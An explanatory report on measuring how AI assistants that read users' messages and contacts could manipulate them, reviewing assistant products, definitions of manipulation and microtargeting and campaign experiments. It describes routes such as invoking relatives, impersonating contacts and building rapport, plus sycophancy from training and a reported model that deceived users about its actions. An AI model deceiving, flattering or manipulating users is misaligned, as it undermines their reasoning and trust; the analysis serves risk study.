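# Measuring how far AI assistants that know a user's relationships can manipulate them

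## What an assistant can know about a user's relationships, and what manipulation means

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers a user's questions and carries out tasks in the user's other software. During 2026, companies gave several widely used assistants access to users' mail, messages, photos and contacts. An assistant with this access can learn about a user's family, work and friendships without being told about them in a chat. Knowledge that helps it draft a reply to a friend could also help it change what the user believes, buys or does. How much it would help has to be measured, and researchers have so far studied the question piecemeal, through experiments on personality-matched advertising, political campaigns, messages from friends, persuasive chatbots and companion apps.

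### What assistants can read

On 20 August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that connects ChatGPT to Apple Messages on newer Macs. According to OpenAI's product change log, *ChatGPT Business* (2026), the plugin can read and search conversations in Apple's iMessage and in the texting standards SMS and RCS, and can prepare or send messages. The user has to install it and grant three permissions, which *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) lists as AppleScript, Accessibility and Full Disk Access. Together, these permissions let a program operate other applications and read files across the machine.

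OpenAI told Sataua that ChatGPT builds no index of the messages and opens them only when a request calls for it. Conversations with ChatGPT stay on the computer by default. If the user stores one in the cloud, any message content in it is stored there too and may be used in the "Memories" that ChatGPT carries from one session to the next. The user's contacts have no say in this. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* pointed out that one member of a group chat who installs the plugin exposes what everybody else wrote. It also noted that the plugin can analyze the whole archive and summarize whom the user talks to and about what, which matters more here than the plugin's ability to send texts.

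By default, the user approves each message and its recipients before the assistant sends it. The user can choose "Allow once" or "Always allow sending to this chat" (iClarified, 2026), and OpenAI warns that the second option removes the last review before a message goes out. OpenAI has also acknowledged that some task settings turn off the approval prompt. The prompt protects the people the user writes to, but it doesn't limit what the assistant tells the user after reading their messages.

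Fortune reported on 14 January 2026 that Google was launching Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets its Gemini assistant draw on a user's Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube history. One use described was planning a family vacation based on past trips and the family's interests, which requires knowing who is in the family. The feature is off by default, and Google said it had trained Gemini to avoid making proactive assumptions about sensitive data such as health.

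Meta's Muse, a free personal agent announced on 8 September 2026 in *Introducing Muse* (2026), goes furthest in recording a user's relationships. It can access services including the user's email inbox and Instagram account. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined its internal instructions and found that every hour Muse updates pages on the user and on the people who appear in the chats, messages and emails it has read, including people who have never used Muse. The pages record how the user met each contact, what they share, what they have quarreled about, and the "tensions and alliances" in the group. Tech Times' *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) summarized a separate WIRED report to the same effect.

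Muse also infers goals the user has not voiced and keeps notes on which prompts work. Its instructions include the example "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." A Meta spokesperson did not dispute TIME's findings, and said users decide how much access Muse gets and can tell it to forget things. Users can read the files, though TIME doubted that most know this.

OpenAI has since moved toward standing assistants too. On 29 September it launched always-on agents called dots (OpenAI, *Introducing dots*), and on 2 December it announced that ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide could use them (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Keverenge (2026) reported that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, carries context between ChatGPT, Slack and Teams, and asks for approval before sensitive actions (*OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). ChatGPT can also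 connect to several Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts accounts at once, according to 9to5Mac (*ChatGPT and Codex now support multiple Gmail and Google Calendar accounts*).

### Maya and the people around her

A social graph represents people as points and their relationships as links. For an assistant, the relevant part is the one surrounding its user. Tie strength is how close two people are, judged by emotional intensity, time spent together, confiding and mutual help. This definition goes back to the sociologist Mark Granovetter in 1973. Relationship knowledge is broader than both and covers what an assistant knows about the people in a user's life, including who they are, how close they are, what they said, and what the user owes them or fears from them.

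Maya, an invented user, illustrates the differences. She has $8,000 in savings and is wondering whether to put it into an investment fund. Her assistant can read her messages, mail and contacts.

Maya and her sister write to each other most days. Her sister once lent her $3,000, which Maya has not finished repaying, and told her in March that she was too timid with money. Maya's manager sends her more messages than anyone else does, nearly all about work. Maya dreads her next performance review and has not mentioned that she is applying for other jobs. She also exchanged messages with a friend for ten years, until they quarreled fourteen months ago. They have not been in touch since, but Maya has twice told her sister that she misses the friend.

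Ranking Maya's contacts by number of recent messages would put the manager first and the friend last. Ranking them by tie strength puts the sister first and the manager well down, since Maya and the manager confide nothing in each other. The friend is hard to place because the feeling is strong, yet Maya and the friend spend no time together and give each other no help. A phone company's log would be enough to draw Maya's graph, but the debt, the job search and the regret over the quarrel appear only in the text of the messages. An assistant that reads that text has a kind of relationship knowledge that earlier holders of social graphs often lacked.

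### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Persuasion is any communication meant to change what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's reasoning, for example through deception. This distinction follows *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), by a group largely from Google DeepMind.

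They define an AI output as rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behavior, beliefs or preferences by giving relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. An output is manipulative if it is likely to have such an effect by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, which instills false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. Coercion is not a form of persuasion, because it relies on threats or "irresistible incentives", whereas persuasion can in principle be resisted.

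Suppose the assistant wants Maya to buy the fund. Showing her its fees and ten-year record is rational persuasion, provided the figures are right and she can follow them. Telling her that her sister has bought it, when she hasn't, is deception. Bringing up the performance review so that she decides while frightened is manipulation, even if everything the assistant says is true. Threatening to tell her manager about the job applications unless she buys is coercion.

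*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of this scheme and tightens parts of it. It separates manipulation from nudging, which changes how options are laid out, whereas El-Sayed and colleagues had counted changes to the choice environment among their mechanisms of persuasion. It also describes manipulation as *deliberately* circumventing a person's capacity to reason, which is hard to apply to a language model because nobody can observe its intentions directly. The 2024 wording is easier to test because it is about what an output is likely to do. The 2026 experiments count manipulative cues and changes of belief and behavior, which doesn't require settling what the model intended.

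Both papers distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Manipulating Maya wrongs her even if the fund does well, because it fails to respect her ability to decide for herself. European law focuses mainly on outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues note that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

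The boundary between manipulation and rational argument is hard to apply in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues concede, and an assistant's knowledge of relationships produces borderline cases. For example, Maya's assistant might truthfully write, "Your sister said in March that you're too timid with money." This could count as "social conformity pressure", one of the manipulative strategies El-Sayed and colleagues list. One of their examples is a model suggesting that someone's choices could bring disapproval from their social circle. But the sister knows Maya's finances, so her opinion may be a relevant fact that belongs in a rational argument.

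Whether the reminder is manipulative depends on facts outside the sentence. Maya's sister may have written again in June to warn her against this fund, and the assistant may have left that out. It may also have chosen the hour because its notes show that Maya gives in late at night. If so, the reminder meets the 2024 definition of manipulation even though every word of it is accurate. If Maya had asked at noon what her sister thought and received both messages, the same quotation would have helped her. To tell these situations apart, a reviewer needs more than the conversation. They need the record from which the assistant chose the reminder and the reason for its timing.

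### Four routes, and who wants the influence

An assistant, or someone who controls one, could use knowledge of Maya's relationships to influence her in four ways. Each closely resembles one of the mechanisms that El-Sayed and colleagues rank by how likely they are to harm a person's reasoning.

| Route | Example with Maya | Nearest mechanism in El-Sayed and colleagues | Their risk ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
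| Tailoring to the person | Presents the fund as a way to repay her sister sooner | Personalisation | Lower |
| Invoking people she knows | Reminds her that her sister finds her timid | Social conformity pressure, a manipulative strategy | Higher |
| Speaking as someone she knows | Writes to her as the estranged friend and praises the fund | Misrepresentation of identity, a form of deception | Higher |
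| Becoming close to her | Acts as her confidant for months, then suggests the fund | Trust and rapport; anthropomorphism | Intermediate |

Personalization ranks low because fitting an argument to someone's circumstances can leave their reasoning intact. Someone with a history of burnout, for example, benefits from hearing the reasons for a break that apply to them. But El-Sayed and colleagues add that personalization can make the harmful mechanisms more effective, as when someone tries to frighten a person they know is anxious. The low rank is therefore weak evidence that an assistant is safe if it combines personalization with other mechanisms.

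Their treatment of peer pressure also needs updating, because an assistant with access to a user's group chat can quote the members without belonging to the group. They had reasoned that an AI system cannot belong to anyone's peer group, so they adapted the idea to cover statements about what most people do or what a person's circle might think.

At least one AI product already has instructions that could help it become close to the user. TIME found that Meta instructs Muse to "strengthen your relationship" with users by noticing inside jokes and shared context, and forbids it to refer to itself as "AI" in voice mode. This shows what Meta designed, but not whether users grow attached or whether attachment makes them easier to persuade.

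The company that runs the assistant may want to influence Maya, and so may its advertisers. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* reported that Meta, Google and OpenAI are exploring different approaches to advertising on their chatbots, and that few rules directly govern persuasion based on what a chatbot knows about its user. Meta says it can use conversations with Meta AI, its general chatbot, to personalize content and ads, though for ads it excludes certain sensitive topics such as health, politics and religion. It says it does not share data from Muse with its advertising system. But Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer, says Mark Zuckerberg stated that Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions. Meta would then earn money when a user buys something,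 even if no advertiser sees the user's data.

An outsider with access may have different aims, such as fraud or blackmail. Fortune noted that someone who breaks into a Google account linked to Personal Intelligence could reach information gathered from several services at once. A thief can now ask the assistant for a summary of who matters to Maya and why, instead of having to piece it together.

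An assistant may also have an aim that nobody chose. Developers train models partly on human ratings of their answers, and El-Sayed and colleagues point out that this can teach a model to project false confidence and to agree with its user. Such a model might tell Maya that her friend was entirely to blame for the quarrel, because people like to hear that they were not at fault. Training can also produce dishonesty. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done.

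These possibilities call for different tests. When an outsider will push the model as hard as possible, the test needs to measure efficacy, meaning how much the attempts change people's beliefs or behavior. Tests for tendencies that come from training also need to measure propensity, meaning how often the model attempts manipulation, whether or not it works. Both measures matter when manipulation could serve a company's commercial aims, since the company can shape the model's habits and find out which attempts succeed.

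### Reading the numbers

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to receive either a message or, for comparison, no message or a neutral one. The treatment effect is the average difference in outcome between the two groups. Maya's case depends on a smaller quantity, the personalization premium, which is the effect of a personalized message minus the effect of the best generic message on the same people. If a generic pitch raises purchases by 6 percentage points and a personalized one raises them by 8, the premium is 2 points. Isolating the effect of relationship knowledge would require comparing two personalized messages, only one of which draws on the people in the user's life.

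Studies report such effects in several units. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 30% to 36% is 6 points. Relative lift divides that difference by the starting value, which makes the same rise a 20% lift. Attitude studies often use a scale from 0 to 100, where a "point" is one step on the scale and doesn't directly measure how many people changed their minds.

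To compare results from different scales, researchers divide the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If answers on a 0-to-100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, a difference of 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers also follow a bell curve, the average person who received the message would score higher than about 58% of those who did not.

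Readers misread odds most often. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p / (1 − p), and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. Suppose 30% of people agree with a claim after a generic message, and personalization raises the odds of agreement by 81%, an odds ratio of 1.81. The starting odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.429. Multiplying by 1.81 gives odds of 0.776, which convert to a probability of 0.776 / 1.776, or about 44%, a gain of 14 percentage points. A reader who mistook the 81% for a rise in probability would expect 54%. The gain also depends on the starting probability. If only 5% agreed after the generic message, the same odds ratio would raise agreement to just 8.7%.

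Relative lift can be much more misleading when the starting rate is low. If 0.1% of the people who see an advertisement buy the product, a 50% lift brings the rate to 0.15%, an increase of 0.05 percentage points, or one additional buyer for every 2,000 people. An increase this small can still be worthwhile for a company with many users. TIME puts Muse's user base at 4 million, and the same lift, applied once to all of them, would mean 2,000 more purchases. The low starting rate also makes the effect hard to detect. By the standard formula, an experiment would need about 78,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

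## Messages matched to a person's personality or demographics

Advertisers and health campaigns were tailoring messages to people's characteristics long before AI assistants had access to anyone's email, so many experiments have tested tailoring. Much of this research concerns psychological microtargeting, in which a persuader infers a person's traits from data, matches a message to those traits and measures whether the person responds more strongly. The traits usually come from the "Big Five" model of personality: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. These experiments measure how much a persuader gains from knowing what kind of person the recipient is. Because the persuader was not told about the recipient's relationships, the results provide a baseline for measuring what that knowledge adds.

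### Inferring traits from digital traces

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) studied 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook Likes, which users give to pages, bands, brands and other things they approve of. Most had also taken a personality test. The researchers built a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. They compressed the columns into 100 components that capture which Likes tend to occur together, then used regression to predict each trait from the components. They checked the predictions on users they had left out when fitting the model.

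The predicted scores correlated with the measured ones at 0.43 for openness and 0.40 for extraversion. For the other three traits and for life satisfaction, the correlations ran from 0.17 to 0.30. A correlation of 0 would mean that Likes don't help predict the score, and 1 that they predict it exactly. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.43 would place about 64% of people in the correct half of the population, compared with 50% by guessing. The questionnaire was noisy too. When people took the openness test twice, their scores correlated at only 0.50, so their Likes were nearly as informative as their own earlier answers.

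Demographic traits were easier to predict. Given one man and one woman, the model could tell which was which 93% of the time, and it could tell a Democrat from a Republican 85% of the time. It did much worse on facts about relationships, scoring between 65% and 73% on whether a user was single and 60% on whether the user's parents had separated before the user turned 21. An assistant that reads someone's messages usually doesn't have to infer either fact.

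Later research found similar accuracy. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Azucar and colleagues, which found correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 between digital traces and the five personality traits. A second meta-analysis, by Marengo and Montag, found an average correlation of about 0.3, and higher accuracy when the model combined several kinds of trace with demographic information.

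*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared personality predictions based on Facebook Likes with the judgments of people who knew the user. Among 86,220 volunteers, the predictions correlated with users' own questionnaire scores at 0.56, and the judgments of their Facebook friends at 0.49. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the computer needed 10 Likes to judge personality better than a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or roommate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes.

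The study shows that a persuader can get a usable estimate of someone's personality with little effort and without asking them anything. The comparison was too narrow to prove that a computer knows someone better than their family does, though people often cite it as proof. The study measured accuracy against the user's own answers to a 100-item questionnaire, and the model had learned from such answers, while friends and relatives filled in a 10-item form. Maya's sister might guess Maya's conscientiousness score badly and still know about the loan, the quarrel and the job applications, which aren't part of any personality score.

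### Matching advertisements to personality on Facebook

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) ran the best-known field test of the whole sequence, reported in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. Facebook let advertisers select users by Likes but not by personality, so the researchers looked up which Likes went with high or low scores on a trait and aimed advertisements at people who had them. For instance, liking "Stargate" or "Computers" marked a user as probably introverted, and liking "Making People Laugh" as probably extraverted.

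One campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to about 3.1 million women over seven days. The researchers wrote some ads for introverts and some for extraverts and showed both kinds to both audiences. They used the same design to advertise a crossword app, with openness in place of extraversion. According to the abstract, ads matched to the viewer's personality led to "up to 50% more purchases". Dividing the number of purchases or installs by the number of people reached gives the absolute rates.

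| Product and audience | Bought or installed per 100,000 reached, matched ad | Same, mismatched ad |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer, introverted women | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Beauty retailer, extraverted women | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Crossword app, low openness | 956 | 415 |
| Crossword app, high openness | 478 | 537 |

Across both audiences, the beauty retailer's matched ads led to 238 purchases among 1,576,505 women, or 15.1 per 100,000. Mismatched ads led to 152 among 1,553,488, or 9.8 per 100,000. Matching thus raised the purchase rate by 54%, which amounts to one additional purchase for roughly every 18,800 women reached. The campaign spent about £8 per purchase on matched ads, against £10.41 and £15.93 on the two mismatched combinations. Matching had no effect on clicks, so the whole difference arose on the retailer's site, after women had clicked.

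These comparisons set a matched ad against one written for the opposite kind of person, which few advertisers would choose to run. The same counts allow a rough estimate of the personalization premium, the gain from matching over showing everyone the best single ad. Women who saw the ads written for introverts, whatever their own personality, made 13.6 purchases per 100,000. Matching added about 1.5 purchases per 100,000 to that, a lift of 11% instead of 54%, and with so few purchases chance could account for it. For the crossword app the premium disappears. Both audiences installed the app more often after seeing the ad meant for people low in openness, so showing everyone that ad would have done at least as well as matching. Choosing the best ad after seeing the results somewhat overstates how well it performs, but not by enough to explain the drop from 54% to 11%.

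In a third campaign, Matz and colleagues compared a tailored ad with a more realistic alternative, a game company's standard ad. The company already targeted people who liked similar games, and the researchers found that this audience leaned towards introversion. The standard ad advertised "intense action", while the tailored ad described a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day. The tailored ad led to 374 installs per 100,000 people reached, compared with 324 for the standard ad, a difference of one install per 2,000 people. The tailored ad may have been better written regardless of the reader's personality, though the researchers report additional evidence that this doesn't fully explain the difference.

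In all three campaigns, the researchers inferred each person's personality from a single Like. They argue that their results are conservative, because a fuller profile would allow better matching. But they chose Likes associated with the extremes of each trait, and matching may work less well on the many people near the middle.

### Whether comparable people saw each ad

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in a 2018 letter that these field studies could not isolate the effect of the message, because Facebook selects who sees each ad rather than showing it to a random sample of the audience. Each time a user could see an ad, Facebook holds an auction, and the winner depends on the advertiser's bid and on a prediction of how likely that user is to respond. If Facebook predicts that one ad will appeal to younger women and another to frequent online shoppers, the two ads will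 reach different people even when the advertiser requests the same audience for both. Any difference in purchases then combines the effect of the wording with the effect of who saw each ad.

In *Reply to Eckles et al.*, Matz and colleagues agreed that such algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies in general, but thought they were unlikely to explain this pattern of results. The beauty campaign gives some support for this view, because each audience bought more after seeing the ad matched to it, whereas an algorithm that simply found better customers for one ad would have raised that ad's sales in both audiences. The crossword campaign gives no such support, because one ad did better everywhere. The beauty results also don't rule out an algorithm that finds different viewers for each pairing of ad and audience. The lack of an effect on clicks makes this possibility harder to dismiss,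 because a difference in *who* clicked would show up in later purchases.

Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) have since measured how common the problem is. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, they checked 181,890 of Meta's A/B tests, which compare two or more versions of a campaign, to see whether the people who saw each version were alike in age, sex, activity and the 72 numbers that Meta uses to summarize a user for ad ranking. In 22% of these comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. In Meta's "Lift" tests, which randomly withhold a campaign from some users, the figure was 0.16%. Most of the researchers work for Meta, but they include Gordon, who had signed the original objection.

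They found that advertisers can reduce the imbalance by giving each version identical targeting, budget, bidding and placement, but few do. Only three tests in the sample met every condition, and a search through two years of tests found 17 more. These figures describe Meta's recent system, not the 2017 campaigns, but they show that the objection is more than theoretical. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) gives advertisers a similar warning, though it advises those who only want to predict which ad will do best on the same platform to keep using the tests. The algorithm's choice of viewers is part of the product for an advertiser, but it confounds a test of whether personality matching changes minds.

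### What pooled studies of matching show

Experiments that assign messages at random avoid this difficulty, and health researchers have run many of them. In *Does Tailoring Matter?* (2007), Noar, Benac and Harris pooled 57 studies of tailored leaflets and letters, with 58,454 participants. In a typical program, people answered questions about, say, their smoking and their reasons for continuing, then received printed advice that fitted their answers. The average correlation between tailoring and healthier behavior was 0.074.

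If two groups are the same size and half of all participants change their behavior, a correlation of 0.074 means that 53.7% of those who received tailored material changed, compared with 46.3% of the others, a gain of 7.4 percentage points. The gain shrinks as the behavior becomes rarer. If only 10% of all participants changed, the same correlation would mean 12.2% against 7.8%. It is also common to square the correlation, which shows that tailoring explains about half of one percent of the variation in behavior. That figure is correct, but it makes a gain that a public health service might value seem negligible.

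However, the average combines different comparisons. Some participants in the comparison groups received a generic leaflet and others received nothing, and the size of the effect depended on which. When tailored material works better than no material, the cause may be information that any leaflet would contain rather than the tailoring.

Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues (2022) pooled 702 experimental tests of motivational matching, in which researchers fit a message to what people want or value. For example, a car advertisement might describe the accidents the car prevents to people who seek safety, and its looks to people who care about status. The average correlation was roughly 0.2, which, read the same way, would mean 60% against 40%. This is much larger than the effect in the health studies, but the design of the experiments can inflate it. Many compare a matched message with a mismatched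 one, as the Facebook studies did. Many also measure attitudes or intentions immediately after people read the message, when any effect is likely to be greatest.

Publication bias further inflates estimates of how well matching works. Journals accept significant results more readily than null ones, and researchers often don't publish their null results. Suppose that matching really shifts attitudes by 0.1 standard deviations, which is a correlation of 0.05, and that many teams test it with 100 people in each group. A result would have to reach about 0.28 standard deviations to be statistically significant, and only about one team in ten would get one that large. If journals publish only those results, the published average will be about 0.35 standard deviations, or a correlation of 0.17. That is more than three times the true effect, and pooling the published studies would make the wrong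 number look more certain. Statistical corrections exist, but they depend on assumptions about which results are missing. Large experiments registered in advance are better evidence because their results are hard to hide.

### Messages that machines chose or wrote

A persuader with enough data can test which argument suits which person, while human writers have to guess. In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested a set of political ads on survey respondents and used machine learning to estimate which ad worked best on which kind of person. They then ran new experiments comparing this targeting with other strategies, including showing everyone the single ad that had done best in the first tests.

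When all the ads promoted the same policy, targeting outperformed the alternatives by an average of 70% or more in relative terms. The advantage appeared mainly for one of the two policies, and it was smaller in a second study, where the researchers used targeting to choose which policy to present to each person. They found no evidence that targeting on several characteristics at once worked better than targeting on one. Their result is the best evidence in this literature that targeted messages can outperform the best generic message, and it suggests that a campaign can gain this advantage with very little personal data.

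Language models removed the need for a human to write each version. In *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT a short prompt that named a trait and asked for a message to suit it. Across seven experiments with 1,788 participants, people found messages that matched their own profile more persuasive than messages that didn't. The messages promoted products and causes ranging from consumer goods to climate action, and the profiles covered characteristics ranging from personality to political ideology. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky reached a similar conclusion about political ads and showed that software could automatically generate the personalized versions and check their fit.

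Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found the opposite in *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 participants' demographic and political details, and it wrote a message for each person in real time. In a preregistered experiment with 8,587 people, these messages raised support for a policy position by 4.83 percentage points, compared with 6.20 points for messages GPT-4 wrote without personal details. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.226). The P value implies an approximate 95% confidence interval of −3.6 to +0.8 points for the benefit of personalizing, so a large benefit from these profiles is unlikely. Varying the kind and number of details made no difference.

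The models in all of these studies are several generations old. A current model can probably write better tailored messages than GPT-4 could, but also better generic ones, and the advantage of tailoring depends on the difference between the two. The 2024 results, whether positive or null, therefore can't replace a test of today's assistants.

Newer studies have not resolved the disagreement. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which some participants saw a pop-up warning that a political ad might target their personality. Matched ads kept their advantage despite the warning. This implies that disclosure, a common proposal for protecting users, may not neutralize tailoring on its own. But the experiments again compared ads that fitted the reader's personality with ads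 that did not. In a 2026 review of research on AI persuasion, Akbulut and colleagues still described the findings on personalization as conflicting and attributed part of the conflict to different definitions of it. They cite a 2025 experiment on conversations with AI in which personalization had only small effects.

In a July 2026 study, *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) gave a model people's own words, which is closer to what an assistant has. The model wrote replies to 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit, meant to coax the writers back to civility. The generic replies were based only on the toxic comment. Other versions also used earlier messages in the thread, the writer's past comments or a summary of the writer's style and interests, and some used a model with additional training. The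 researchers chose six of 36 set-ups to test against the generic one. In these tests, 2,444 raters saw only the comment and reply, and 2,353 also saw the context.

Two set-ups did better than the generic version on some measures, and four did worse on nearly all of them. The two successful set-ups used the original model without additional training. One added the preceding messages, and the other added those messages and ten of the writer's past comments. Raters who did not see the context rated only the version with past comments as significantly more likely than the generic one to persuade the writer, while raters who saw the context did so only for the version without past comments. The study therefore supports reading the conversation before replying, but it offers little sign that the writer's history helped further. Length may also have affected the results, since replies that drew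 on the history averaged 74 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), compared with 56 for the generic ones.

The failures came from additional training rather than bad personalization. Given the same context and history, the original model always wrote a recognizable attempt to moderate, while a version further trained on counter-arguments and Reddit conversations failed to do so in 90.6% of its replies. The study used Llama 2, an open model released in 2023, and a newer model might make better use of a person's history.

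### Why the results conflict

The raters in that study judged whether a reply would persuade somebody else. Matz, Teeny and colleagues also relied largely on people's own assessments of the messages, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts compared the views of people who had and had not read a message. A message that feels written for the reader may earn a high rating without changing the reader's views or behavior. Cima and colleagues describe a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which a generic warning reduced hateful posting, while replies fitted to the hateful post, which raters might well have preferred, made subsequent posts more toxic.

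The choice of comparison can produce an even larger disagreement within a single set of data. Suppose the company behind Maya's investment fund tests four pitches on equal numbers of cautious and adventurous savers. The figures are invented and give the percentage of savers who buy.

| Pitch | Cautious savers | Adventurous savers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Safety | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
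| Growth | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| The company's usual pitch | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Fees and ten-year record, in plain words | 9 | 10 | 9.5 |

When cautious savers get the safety pitch and adventurous savers get the growth pitch, 10% buy. A researcher who compares this matching with the reverse assignment, where 5% buy, will report that matching doubles sales. One who compares it with the company's usual pitch will report a gain of 3 percentage points, or 43%. Compared with the plain account of fees and performance, the gain is half a point, or 5%, and detecting it with 80% power would take about 55,000 people in each group. All three results are correct, but only the last is the personalization premium as defined here, and researchers can measure it only if they include the plain account in the study.

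Researchers should choose the best generic message using one group of people and measure its effect on another, as Tappin and colleagues did by testing ads beforehand. Otherwise luck will partly determine which message wins, and the comparison will be unfair to matching. The comparison can just as easily be unfair to the generic message if researchers spend weeks on the tailored messages and an afternoon on the generic one, because the result will then reflect the difference in effort.

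The table's figures also depend on the company knowing which savers are cautious. If it infers this from Likes, with the 64% accuracy that a correlation of 0.43 allows, 36% of savers receive the wrong pitch and purchases fall to 8.2%, below the 9.5% from the plain pitch. The company would need to classify 90% of savers correctly to break even. Personalizing from thin profiles can therefore sell less than the plain pitch, even when a perfectly matched message would be the most persuasive.

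For that reason, weak results from thin profiles don't show what an assistant could do with a person's messages. The Facebook campaigns used one Like per person, and GPT-4 had a short list of demographic and political details. Maya's assistant could learn whether she is cautious with money by reading her sister's complaints about it. Better information would reduce wrong pitches, but it could not raise sales above what a correctly matched pitch achieves, which in the invented example is only half a point more than the plain facts would sell. For relationship knowledge to add more, it would have to provide a more persuasive message than the existing ones, such as one about repaying the sister.

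## Political advertising and campaign contact in the field

Most of the tailoring experiments recorded people's reactions within minutes of a message. Elections are a harder test, because a message helps a campaign only if it changes how people vote or gets them to turn out, perhaps months later. Political scientists have run hundreds of randomized experiments on campaign messages. Writers on AI use the results as a baseline when they call a chatbot several times as persuasive as a political ad.

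In a survey experiment, participants agree to watch an ad and answer questions immediately afterwards. In a field experiment, researchers randomize which voters a real campaign tries to reach, then measure the effect separately using later surveys, election returns or public records of who voted. Effects are usually smaller in the field, and the reasons matter for judging what an AI assistant could do outside a study.

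### Ads that people had to watch

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) describes a survey experiment repeated in 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential race. Each week, 1,000 or 2,000 Americans watched either campaign ads or an ad for car insurance. In total, the researchers tested 49 campaign ads on 34,000 people. The average ad moved a candidate's rating by 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

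Coppock and colleagues looked for differences in how groups of people responded to political ads and found little. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, as did people inside and outside the battleground states. One partial exception was that Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic ads. Larger differences would have mattered because a small average effect could conceal ads that work well on some people and backfire on others, and a persuader who could tell these people apart would have a lot to gain. The results limit what a campaign could gain by targeting on party or state, but the researchers did not measure personality or anything about people's relationships.

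*How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 146 survey experiments that 51 US campaigns had run on their own ads in 2018 and 2020, with more than 500,000 respondents. The researchers had the complete archive of the testing company, Swayable, so publication bias could not inflate the results. The average ad moved vote choice toward its candidate by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale in the 2020 presidential race, 1.2 points in that year's other races and 2.3 points in the 2018 races.

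The effects of the 617 ads had a standard deviation about half the size of the average effect, so a good ad could easily be 50% more persuasive than a typical one. Campaigns had to test their ads to find out which would do best, because tone, emotion, testimonials and the other features that campaigners debate did not consistently predict it.

### Real campaigns and real voters

Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 field experiments and added nine of their own with the canvassing organization Working America in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). In the new experiments, the organization enrolled voters in online surveys covering dozens of subjects. Canvassers then knocked on their doors and delivered either a political pitch or a placebo script. Kalla and Broockman compared follow-up survey answers only among people who had come to the door, so everyone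 in the treatment group had met a canvasser.

Kalla and Broockman's best estimate is that campaign contact within two months of a general election has zero effect on vote choice. Their best guess from earlier studies was that a campaign persuades about one voter in 800, and their most optimistic reading was one in 175. With their new experiments included, the estimated effect of canvassing and phone calls was 0.58 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.50 to 1.66). The organization that canvassed in the new experiments raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a 2015 mayoral primary, so poor canvassing doesn't explain the result. The canvassers were strangers to the voters, and a message from a friend may work differently.

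In one promising exception, Working America used early experiments to learn which voters responded to its canvassers, then concentrated on similar voters. Kalla and Broockman (2017) reported in a summary for campaigns that, in one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. In the full paper, they warn that such exceptions could be flukes. If the gain is real, it came from knowing how people respond to persuasion. Meta's Muse records this kind of information about individuals when it notes which prompts work on them.

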